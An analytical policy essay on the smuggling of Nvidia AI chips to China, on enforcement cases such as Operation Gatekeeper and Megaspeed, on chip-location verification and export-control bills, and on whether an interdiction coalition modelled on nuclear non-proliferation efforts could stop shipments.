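American authorities seized chips in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. One order was for 2,400 chips worth $55.6 million, according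 to court documents that The Wire China obtained.

Prosecutors charged two other men with related offences. They say that intermediaries bought chips by pretending that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then put a false brand name on the chips, and the export papers described them as generic computer parts. The authorities seized more than $50 million worth in the whole operation. According to the charges, one defendant was still discussing what story to tell to get the equipment back after the authorities had detained at least some of it. The public account leaves out what first drew their attention.

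Another 1,776 chips in the case reached China, according to Epoch AI, which cites the plea agreement. Even so, this is the clearest public example of the government catching AI chips before they arrived. It seems to have caught them largely inside the United States, where American officials needed nobody else's permission to search.

In a second case from March 2026, the sellers stopped the trade before any chips moved. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* describes an alleged plan to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The orders were worth $170 million, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*. The first order fell through because the chip manufacturer could not verify that the chips had a legitimate user in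 Thailand. In April 2024 one of the men tried to order 500 servers through a different Thai company, and that sale also failed. Investigators later obtained the men's text messages.

Nvidia told CRN, a trade magazine, that the case "shows that our due diligence process works well" (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The process worked here, but if the Super Micro indictment is accurate, a buyer with help inside the manufacturer got a far larger order through similar checks at about the same time.

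### Singapore and the Megaspeed investigation

Singapore charged three people with fraud in February 2025 over servers that the media linked to Nvidia chips. CNAS puts their value at $390 million. Epoch AI lists two sets of alleged diversions: about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million, and about 10,000 worth $250 million that it attributes to Aperia, a cloud company. These add up to exactly $390 million, so they are probably two parts of the same affair. Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty. None of these accounts mentions a seizure of the servers en route to China.

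The largest open case involves another company in Singapore, Megaspeed, which rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request and could find only about 86,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited later denied having Megaspeed's servers.

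Nvidia has since said that visits to more warehouses accounted for "substantially" all the chips, but it has not published a count. An outside count would be more convincing because Nvidia has a commercial interest in the answer. Megaspeed denies smuggling anything. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

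The result will affect estimates of smuggling as well as the company. If the 50,000 chips really were in warehouses, the alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list would total about two-fifths less computing power.

### Checking where the chips are

A manufacturer is responsible for what a reseller does with its chips only if it has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. Under BIS guidance, however, a seller must ask questions when a sale has suspicious features and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Once the chips are abroad, somebody has to check that they have stayed with the approved buyer. Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways to do this.

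| Method | What the checker does | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Papers can be false |
| Site inspection | Visits the data centre and compares serial numbers | High | Slow and costly |
| Remote video | Views the data centre by camera | Medium | Easier to stage than a visit |
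| Return request | Asks the owner at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips | High | Untried for export controls |
| Delay measurement | Times the chip's replies to a server at a known place | High | Reveals little before somebody installs the chip |

The Super Micro case shows that the rating for inspections holds only if the inspector is careful. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the machines work and to check the serial numbers for signs of tampering. Inspectors should also check the identity of the people showing them round, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

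BIS has little money for such visits. CNAS put the agency's 2025 budget at $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcement, and calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would be too little. They propose that chip companies and accredited private auditors do much of the checking.

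Delay measurement is cheaper because it needs no visit. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key so that another device cannot answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

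The method can prove that an honest owner still has the chip in the right region, but it cannot find a disconnected chip, such as one in a shipping crate. BIS would learn from missing replies which buyer to investigate, perhaps weeks after the goods had left. To stop a shipment in transit, officials would still need to know which container to open.

### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

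A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. This was only a committee vote, though some accounts treat it as approval by Congress. The committee had little disagreement about the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while a bill-tracking page, wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, instead lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0.

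The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The department could choose location checks based on signal delay or periodic audits at the buyer's site, since both would qualify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a buyer who knows the date can prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case support the point.

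Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Senator Banks's office in July 2026, the Senate version would include the Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one that three chip bills, presumably the three in the July report, needed to join the package. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December, so none of the bills was law.

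The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is one generation ahead of the H200. The ban would at least make the rule for those chips easier to apply, because no shipment of them to China could have a licence.

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who give BIS credible information about illegal exports. It passed the Senate in May 2026 but still needed to pass the House, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Rewards could be good value for an agency with few inspectors, because staff at a warehouse or logistics firm may know about a diversion before any auditor arrives.

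### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

A Chinese company can also rent time on restricted chips in a foreign data centre. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's computing power for AI.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the rentals. BIS (2026) says the rule should keep companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the details in *BIS Issues Interim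 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by splitting the chips between two buildings.

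The rule also applies if the use changes later. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and then wants to rent half of them to a Chinese firm. It would need a licence to do so, even though the original sale was lawful. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

A port search would not catch this kind of violation, because the goods, the papers and the buyer could all be in order and the breach would depend on who used the chips afterwards.

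The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS cited the risk of diversion. It can now question many large orders like the one in the Super Micro case before the servers ship, if it has enough staff to read the applications properly. The rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that the Trump administration had said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

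### What allied governments may control

The United States claims legal authority over the chips wherever they go, but its officials cannot follow them everywhere. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but to put the reseller on trial, the Justice Department needs an arrest and usually an extradition. One of the three defendants in the Super Micro case was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracing chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical without a formal arrangement with that company's government.

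A country can search its own ports and warehouses for chips, but its officials often cannot act because the shipment breaks no local law. Sending a server from Singapore to Shenzhen without an American licence breaks American law, but it breaks Singapore's law only if Singapore has its own rule against it.

Malaysia adopted such a rule in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit under its Strategic Trade Act for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance American AI chips. Officials without such a rule can still act against false customs declarations, and could have done so over the "generic computer parts" of Operation Gatekeeper if the papers had been presented in their port. Singapore instead charged its defendants with fraud, which works if the buyer lied to the supplier about who would use the servers, but not if the supplier knew the truth.

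A government may also regulate the data centres on its territory. It could require them to identify their customers, for instance, or to let inspectors count the chips. It would then know more about rentals than any American exporter does.

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members of the World Trade Organization, which include China, must in principle let one another's goods pass through their territory and may not restrict exports by quota or licence. Article XXI makes an exception for essential security interests. Governments have wide freedom to define these interests, though a trade panel held in 2019 that it could review whether they had met the exception's conditions. A government that restricted chips with military uses would have a reasonable defence, but a weaker one if it said it was only protecting an American company's lead.

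Epoch AI notes that selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so smugglers face no such obstacle there. Once the servers cross the border, no government that can seize them has a reason to.

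## Whether a coalition could intercept AI hardware bound for non-members

Researchers have published several plans for groups of countries to keep AI chips away from non-members. In most of them, members would refuse to sell chips to non-members and would track the chips they sold to each other. Few plans deal with shipments already on their way to a forbidden buyer, which is the problem the Initiative was set up to solve.

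### Plans for denying chips to outsiders

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would set safety rules for advanced AI, and members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield would build the system in stages. Members would first give every chip a unique identity and register its transfers. The register could begin with reports from only six companies. Members would then record who held each chip, make the last holder answer for any that went missing, and audit a random sample. Later they would require security features on the chips themselves.

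The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligence, has drafted a stricter treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Three of the draft's articles affect shipments:

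- Under Article V, a member that wanted to move chips would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. If the chips were going abroad, the sender and the receiver would settle the route and custody with the coalition's technical staff.
- Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the coalition.
- Article XII lists "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters" among the measures that members could take as a last resort, next to cyber sabotage and military strikes.

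Article XII is meant for emergencies, when there is credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence or is about to, and not for routine customs work. In a companion post about non-members, the MIRI Technical Governance Team again puts seizing hardware near the end of a scale that starts with sanctions. The post does not explain who would stop a shipment of chips at an airport. The proposed approach is to deny non-members new chips while their old ones wear out, and to offer supervised use of the coalition's computers to those who join.

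In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Officers would visit buyers, and chips could shut themselves down if moved to an unauthorised country. The authors discuss transit only briefly, listing "report suspicious shipments to allies" among the hard problems of chip security without giving a procedure for it.

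A plan published by The Republic of Agora (2024) comes closest to the way the Initiative works. A few BIS experts would sit in regional units with customs officers from partner countries. They would share intelligence, identify cargoes that looked risky and intercept shipments. Only sellers and logistics firms that had passed a screening could handle the chips.

None of these papers appears to use the Initiative as a model. Belfield lists six other arrangements as parallels, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Scher and colleagues cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group and CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated restrictions on exports to the Communist bloc. In all of these, suppliers agree on what may leave their own countries. Such agreements are a sensible place to start with chips, because so few companies make them, but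 they do not settle what happens when an approved buyer in Thailand re-exports the servers.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, already includes some of the members such a coalition would need. Its founding declaration, as quoted by Asia Times, recognizes "the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, so each country enforces its own rules, as in the Initiative. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary who promotes the group, has described it as industrial policy and as a way to keep China from buying ports. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* places it in a line of American programmes that includes the Minerals Security Partnership of 2022, which aimed to secure supplies.

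In November 2026 ten of the partners went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the declaration as a promise to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared endeavour. According to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), it is meant to strengthen efforts against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology.

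Singapore and the Emirates are useful members because so much cargo changes planes and ships there. India's signature is notable because the country has stayed out of the Initiative for more than twenty years. But Malaysia and Thailand, which appear in several known or alleged smuggling routes, did not sign. Neither did Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

The group may be moving towards cargo checks. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama and questions how the United States will fund and monitor it. Panama would be an odd place to look for smuggled chips, since the known routes to China run through Asia.

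Cytera, in *Pax Silica Can It Stop China*, complains that the partners' responsibilities are unclear and quotes the analyst Pablo Chavez's summary of American policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Chavez's criticism is fair for chips, because the United States would be asking Singapore's customs officers to delay profitable cargo bound for China while itself licensing H200 sales there.

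### Chips and centrifuge parts as cargo

Resolution 1540 obliges every state to control weapons-related goods that pass through its ports, but no similar rule covers chips. In a country without chip controls, officers may know exactly what a cargo is and who wants it and still have no grounds to keep it, much like the Spanish captain who found the So San's missiles. A false manifest can supply grounds, as it did for India with the Ku Wol San, but not when smugglers declare the cargo accurately. A coalition that asked its members only to use their existing powers, as the Initiative does, would achieve less with chips than with centrifuges, because its members would first have to pass laws.

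AI hardware can also travel by air, whereas the BBC China's cargo went by sea. CNAS's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If they all went in eight-chip servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, that would be 17,500 servers, with a total weight of almost 2,300 tonnes. Large cargo planes carrying 100 tonnes each could move them in 23 flights, or a few dozen if bulky packing left some of the capacity unused. Spread evenly over the year, the shipments would average about 48 servers a day.

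Each server holds eight chips worth $30,000 apiece, or $240,000 in total, so a seller can easily afford air freight. Interceptors then have hours rather than days to act, and they cannot board a plane in flight. The American boarding agreements with Liberia, Panama and other ship registries would be of little use. Customs officers would have to find the servers at an airport, before departure or during a stop, or at a land border.

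A coalition would have a better chance of recognizing AI hardware than centrifuge parts. The Malaysian nuclear specialists who saw photographs of the BBC China's cargo could not say whether the parts belonged to a centrifuge. An AI server has a model name and serial numbers, and Scher and colleagues note that engineers can identify today's AI chips by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. A smuggler can put a false label on the box, as workers allegedly did in Operation Gatekeeper, but an expert who opens it should soon be able to identify the hardware.

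It is harder to tell whether the shipment is illegal. Centrifuge casings bound for a secret enrichment plant have no innocent explanation, but thousands of ordinary companies buy AI servers. The rules on which chips are forbidden also change. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* recounts that BIS revised them in 2023 after Nvidia had sold China weaker chips that the agency believed gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

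The supply of AI chips is clearly easier to control than that of nuclear goods. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the processors' finest patterns. Khan's network could get centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory that normally served the car and oil industries, but no smuggler can get an H100 made that way. Every H100 starts with a company that governments can regulate, so a government has a much better chance of stopping a sale before the chips leave than at an airport afterwards.

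### What a seizure costs the buyer

The remaining difference is how seizures affect the buyer. Suppose a buyer pays a price p for each of N chips and the coalition seizes a share q of them. The buyer receives N(1 − q) chips, so each one that arrives has cost p/(1 − q). If the coalition seizes 20 per cent, each chip that arrives costs 25 per cent more, so a $30,000 chip in effect costs $37,500. The coalition would have to seize half the chips to double the effective price.

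Known seizures are far below that. American authorities took more than $50 million worth of chips in Operation Gatekeeper. The estimated trade for 2024 was 140,000 chips, worth $4.2 billion at $30,000 each. A seizure the size of Gatekeeper's would be about 1 per cent of that trade and would make the remaining chips about 1 per cent more expensive.

The formula leaves out deterrence. A freight company that risks losing its business, or whose managers could go to prison, will charge more or refuse the job. A seizure can also lead investigators to the people behind the shipment, as the BBC China's cargo helped expose Khan. So the cost to buyers would probably rise faster than 1/(1 − q), but a buyer with billions to spend on AI may accept a much higher price.

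A centrifuge plant is more vulnerable to seizures than a stock of chips because its parts are useless separately. Libya's stationary parts, for example, were useless without rotors. If a plant needs ten different kinds of part, each sent in its own consignment with a 20 per cent chance of seizure, the chance that all ten get through is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Someone who orders chips and loses 20 per cent of them still has 80 per cent of the computing power. The plant's owner can reorder a missing part, but must find a supplier who is willing to try again, and the new order gives the intelligence services another chance to detect the purchase.

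### How few chips would matter

The coalition's goal determines whether stopping 20 per cent of the chips is a success. If the goal is to slow a rival, every seized server helps a little. In 2023 a leading AI laboratory needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to train a model. CNAS (2023) judged that China would be significantly hindered if enforcement cut the flow to tens or hundreds of chips a year.

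MIRI's treaty has the more demanding aim of preventing anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. If a laboratory outside the treaty obtained enough chips to do that in a reasonable time, the coalition would have failed in this aim, however many other chips it had seized. The limit is low, since by Scher and colleagues' figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train. The table below also gives times for 10^26 operations, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard threshold for extra government scrutiny.

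The times in the table are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips run at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers. The weights are again based on 130 kilograms for an eight-chip server.

| H100 chips | Servers | Weight | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 260 kg | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 13 | 1.7 tonnes | 117 days | 32 years |
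| 1,000 | 125 | 16 tonnes | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 163 tonnes | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 1,625 tonnes | 3 hours | 12 days |

The treaty's limit of 16 chips amounts to two servers, which would fit in a van. No customs service could be expected to catch every shipment of that size, and the limit was set there partly because two servers would take two years to reach the forbidden amount of training. The greater danger is that a buyer combines many small shipments. A thousand chips would fill less than a fifth of a cargo plane and would reach that amount of training in under two weeks. If smugglers kept sending 140,000 chips a year, the coalition would have to stop more than 99 per cent of them to keep deliveries below a thousand. Searches in transit could not achieve this, so controls on sales would have to prevent most of the attempts.

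A buyer aiming for 10^26 operations would probably want at least 10,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide after they arrive. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw seven megawatts. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres of about this size, but that finding clusters of a thousand chips is doubtful and those below a hundred may be quite hard to find. The coalition would therefore have a second chance to discover large consignments, though by then the chips would be in a building in another country rather than passing through a member's airport.

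### The best case for a coalition

Searches in transit would be most useful as a supplement to strict controls on sales, if the main transit countries joined the coalition and members could use a register of chips to know what to look for. The register could partly replace the spies on whom the BBC China operation depended, because Nvidia and the server makers already know which machines they sold and to whom.

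Suppose a register lists 500 servers at a data centre in Malaysia, and their owner has agreed not to move them without approval. A freight company then brings 40 crates of "computer parts" to Kuala Lumpur airport. An officer opens one, checks the serial numbers against the register and finds that nobody approved the transfer. The officer can hold the crates for that reason alone, without anyone having to prove where they were going or what the buyer planned to do, which were the difficult questions with dual-use goods.

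An officer could not tell from the register which crate to open. If chips at a data centre stopped responding to location checks, officials could watch cargo leaving the nearest airports more closely, but the crates could be in China the next morning, so a tip from somebody at the warehouse would be better.

This plan also needs members that the hardware passes through. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, an article supporting location checks, claims that half of the AI processors shipped to Malaysia in one month went on to China. If that is even roughly right, Malaysia's cooperation would matter more than that of most of Europe. Countries that little suspicious cargo passes through have been easier to recruit to the Initiative.

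A government inside the coalition might also help the smugglers or stop looking for them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a system in which members share a list of restricted countries and an international authority licenses the exports. It concludes that such a system would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it. Regular audits would help, but a country that had already bought its chips could refuse the auditors.

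Better chips could make much of this searching unnecessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes mechanisms built into chips that would let an owner prove they were being used on agreed terms. Members could then sell to outsiders under conditions, and a chip that needed regular permission to run would be of little use to a thief. But the chips now in circulation have no such mechanisms, so smuggled servers will work as well as legal ones until those chips are replaced. Scher and colleagues think that versions strong enough to resist a capable government are probably two to five years away, and Hendrycks and colleagues regard even good ones as a supplement to export controls.

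### Rented chips and home-made chips

Customs has nothing to seize when a foreign company rents a member's chips over the internet. Rentals would probably grow as customs searches improved, because renting would become cheaper than smuggling. Renting is still better for the coalition than smuggling, because a data centre can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a server once it is in Shenzhen.

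The MIRI treaty would let outsiders keep renting computing power, because inspectors would monitor every large cluster. According to the proposal, members could ban rentals if necessary. A coalition without inspectors would have to trust data-centre companies to identify their customers, who can hide behind shell companies as easily as hardware buyers can.

A coalition also cannot intercept chips that a country makes for itself. CNAS counts both Huawei's chips and smuggled chips among China's sources of computing power. The MIRI team thinks China is making slow progress in copying the foreign supply chain, and that no outsider could make the best chips if China and the close allies of the United States were all members. If China stayed outside, its companies could eventually supply other non-members too. Those shipments would contain no American technology subject to American law, and countries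 along the route would have little reason to stop them.

Chipmaking machines resemble centrifuge rotors more than chips do. They are few and large, and a factory that lacks one may be unable to produce the most advanced chips at a competitive cost. Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of this equipment even between members, because a factory can keep producing for years after its owner leaves the treaty. But interception would add little, because the Dutch government can stop ASML from exporting an extreme-ultraviolet machine by refusing a licence, and it is hard to imagine anybody smuggling one.

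### China as the target or as a founder

China is now the main target of chip controls, and Pax Silica was set up with it in mind. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reports on an American draft letter of August 2026 to the 35 countries that had signed up to the group or to a related statement on AI. The letter would tell them they could not also join China's rival framework.

Intercepting AI hardware bound for China would be a difficult demand for countries that trade heavily with both China and the United States. When the Initiative's members issued their statement on Iran in 2023, none of the endorsing states that border Iran signed it, and China can do much more economic harm to its neighbours than Iran can to its own. China also dominates the refining of several minerals that chipmakers need. A government in South-East Asia might well join the coalition to please Washington and then search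 very few shipments. Threatening to exclude it would not expose the lack of searches, because customs officers can always say that they found nothing.

Belfield expects another kind of resentment, because the Secure Chips Agreement would divide the world into countries that may have the best chips and countries that may not, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates could object. Belfield replies that present controls already exclude China and that the agreement would at least give it a way back in. This is reasonable if members would sell to China once it complied. But many supporters of the current controls want to preserve an American lead, and Chinese compliance with safety rules would not satisfy them.

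If China helped found the coalition, as Scher and colleagues propose, interception would be much easier. The biggest market for smuggled chips would disappear, and Chinese customs officers would be looking for them too. Most of the remaining non-members would be smaller countries that depend on trade with China, the United States or both.

The law could change as well. If China and the United States agreed, and the other three permanent members of the Security Council did not object, the Council could require every state to control AI chips, much as Resolution 1540 did for weapons-related goods. It could also authorize navies and customs services to search for them. A coalition without China has no prospect of such a resolution, because China could veto it.

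Without one, Article XII of the MIRI treaty would be a weak basis for stopping a foreign ship or forcing down a plane. It relies on the right of self-defence, which it says may require action before an attack. Lawyers disagree about whether states have a right to act that early, and a shipment of servers is at most a distant threat. The members would also promise not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression, but that promise would not bind a non-member whose ship they had seized.

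Hendrycks and colleagues think that China could come to share the aim out of self-preservation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to get it, and they argue that the same reasoning applies to chips. The comparison works for terrorists and small pariah states, but it is less convincing for a treaty that would also limit China and the United States, since each would suspect the other of hiding chips. Under the MIRI draft, a surprise inspection needs the agreement of both countries, so either could block one on its own territory, which gives the other some reason to worry. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

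### Better algorithms

The most serious objection to this approach is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this progress, together with weak enforcement and a growing grey market, has already undermined the belief that chips are a permanent chokepoint. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, attributes most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years to better algorithms.

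Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two servers could do in three years' time what 54 can do today. This is why their treaty would restrict research on algorithms as well as chips, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. A coalition like the Initiative could not enforce restrictions on algorithms, because people can email an algorithm across a border.

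The usual reply is that developers also need chips to find better algorithms. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times the computing power available for experiments to the power 0.45. In this model, a laboratory that lost half its chips but kept all its researchers would progress at 0.5^0.45, or about 73 per cent, of its former speed. One that lost nine-tenths of its chips would progress at about 35 per cent. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

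Having fewer chips would therefore slow a non-member's own research, though less than proportionally, and the non-member could still read, buy or steal what laboratories elsewhere had discovered. The MIRI team accepts that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could, in the extreme, cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a country with little computing power many years. That may be too optimistic if the country can copy from laboratories that have much more.

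Chatham House would add other controls, including limits on who may use the most capable models. Interception would become harder with each year of progress. Ten thousand H100s weigh about 163 tonnes in their servers. If the estimate of a threefold annual gain is right, about 370 H100s could do the same work three years later, and they would weigh about six tonnes.
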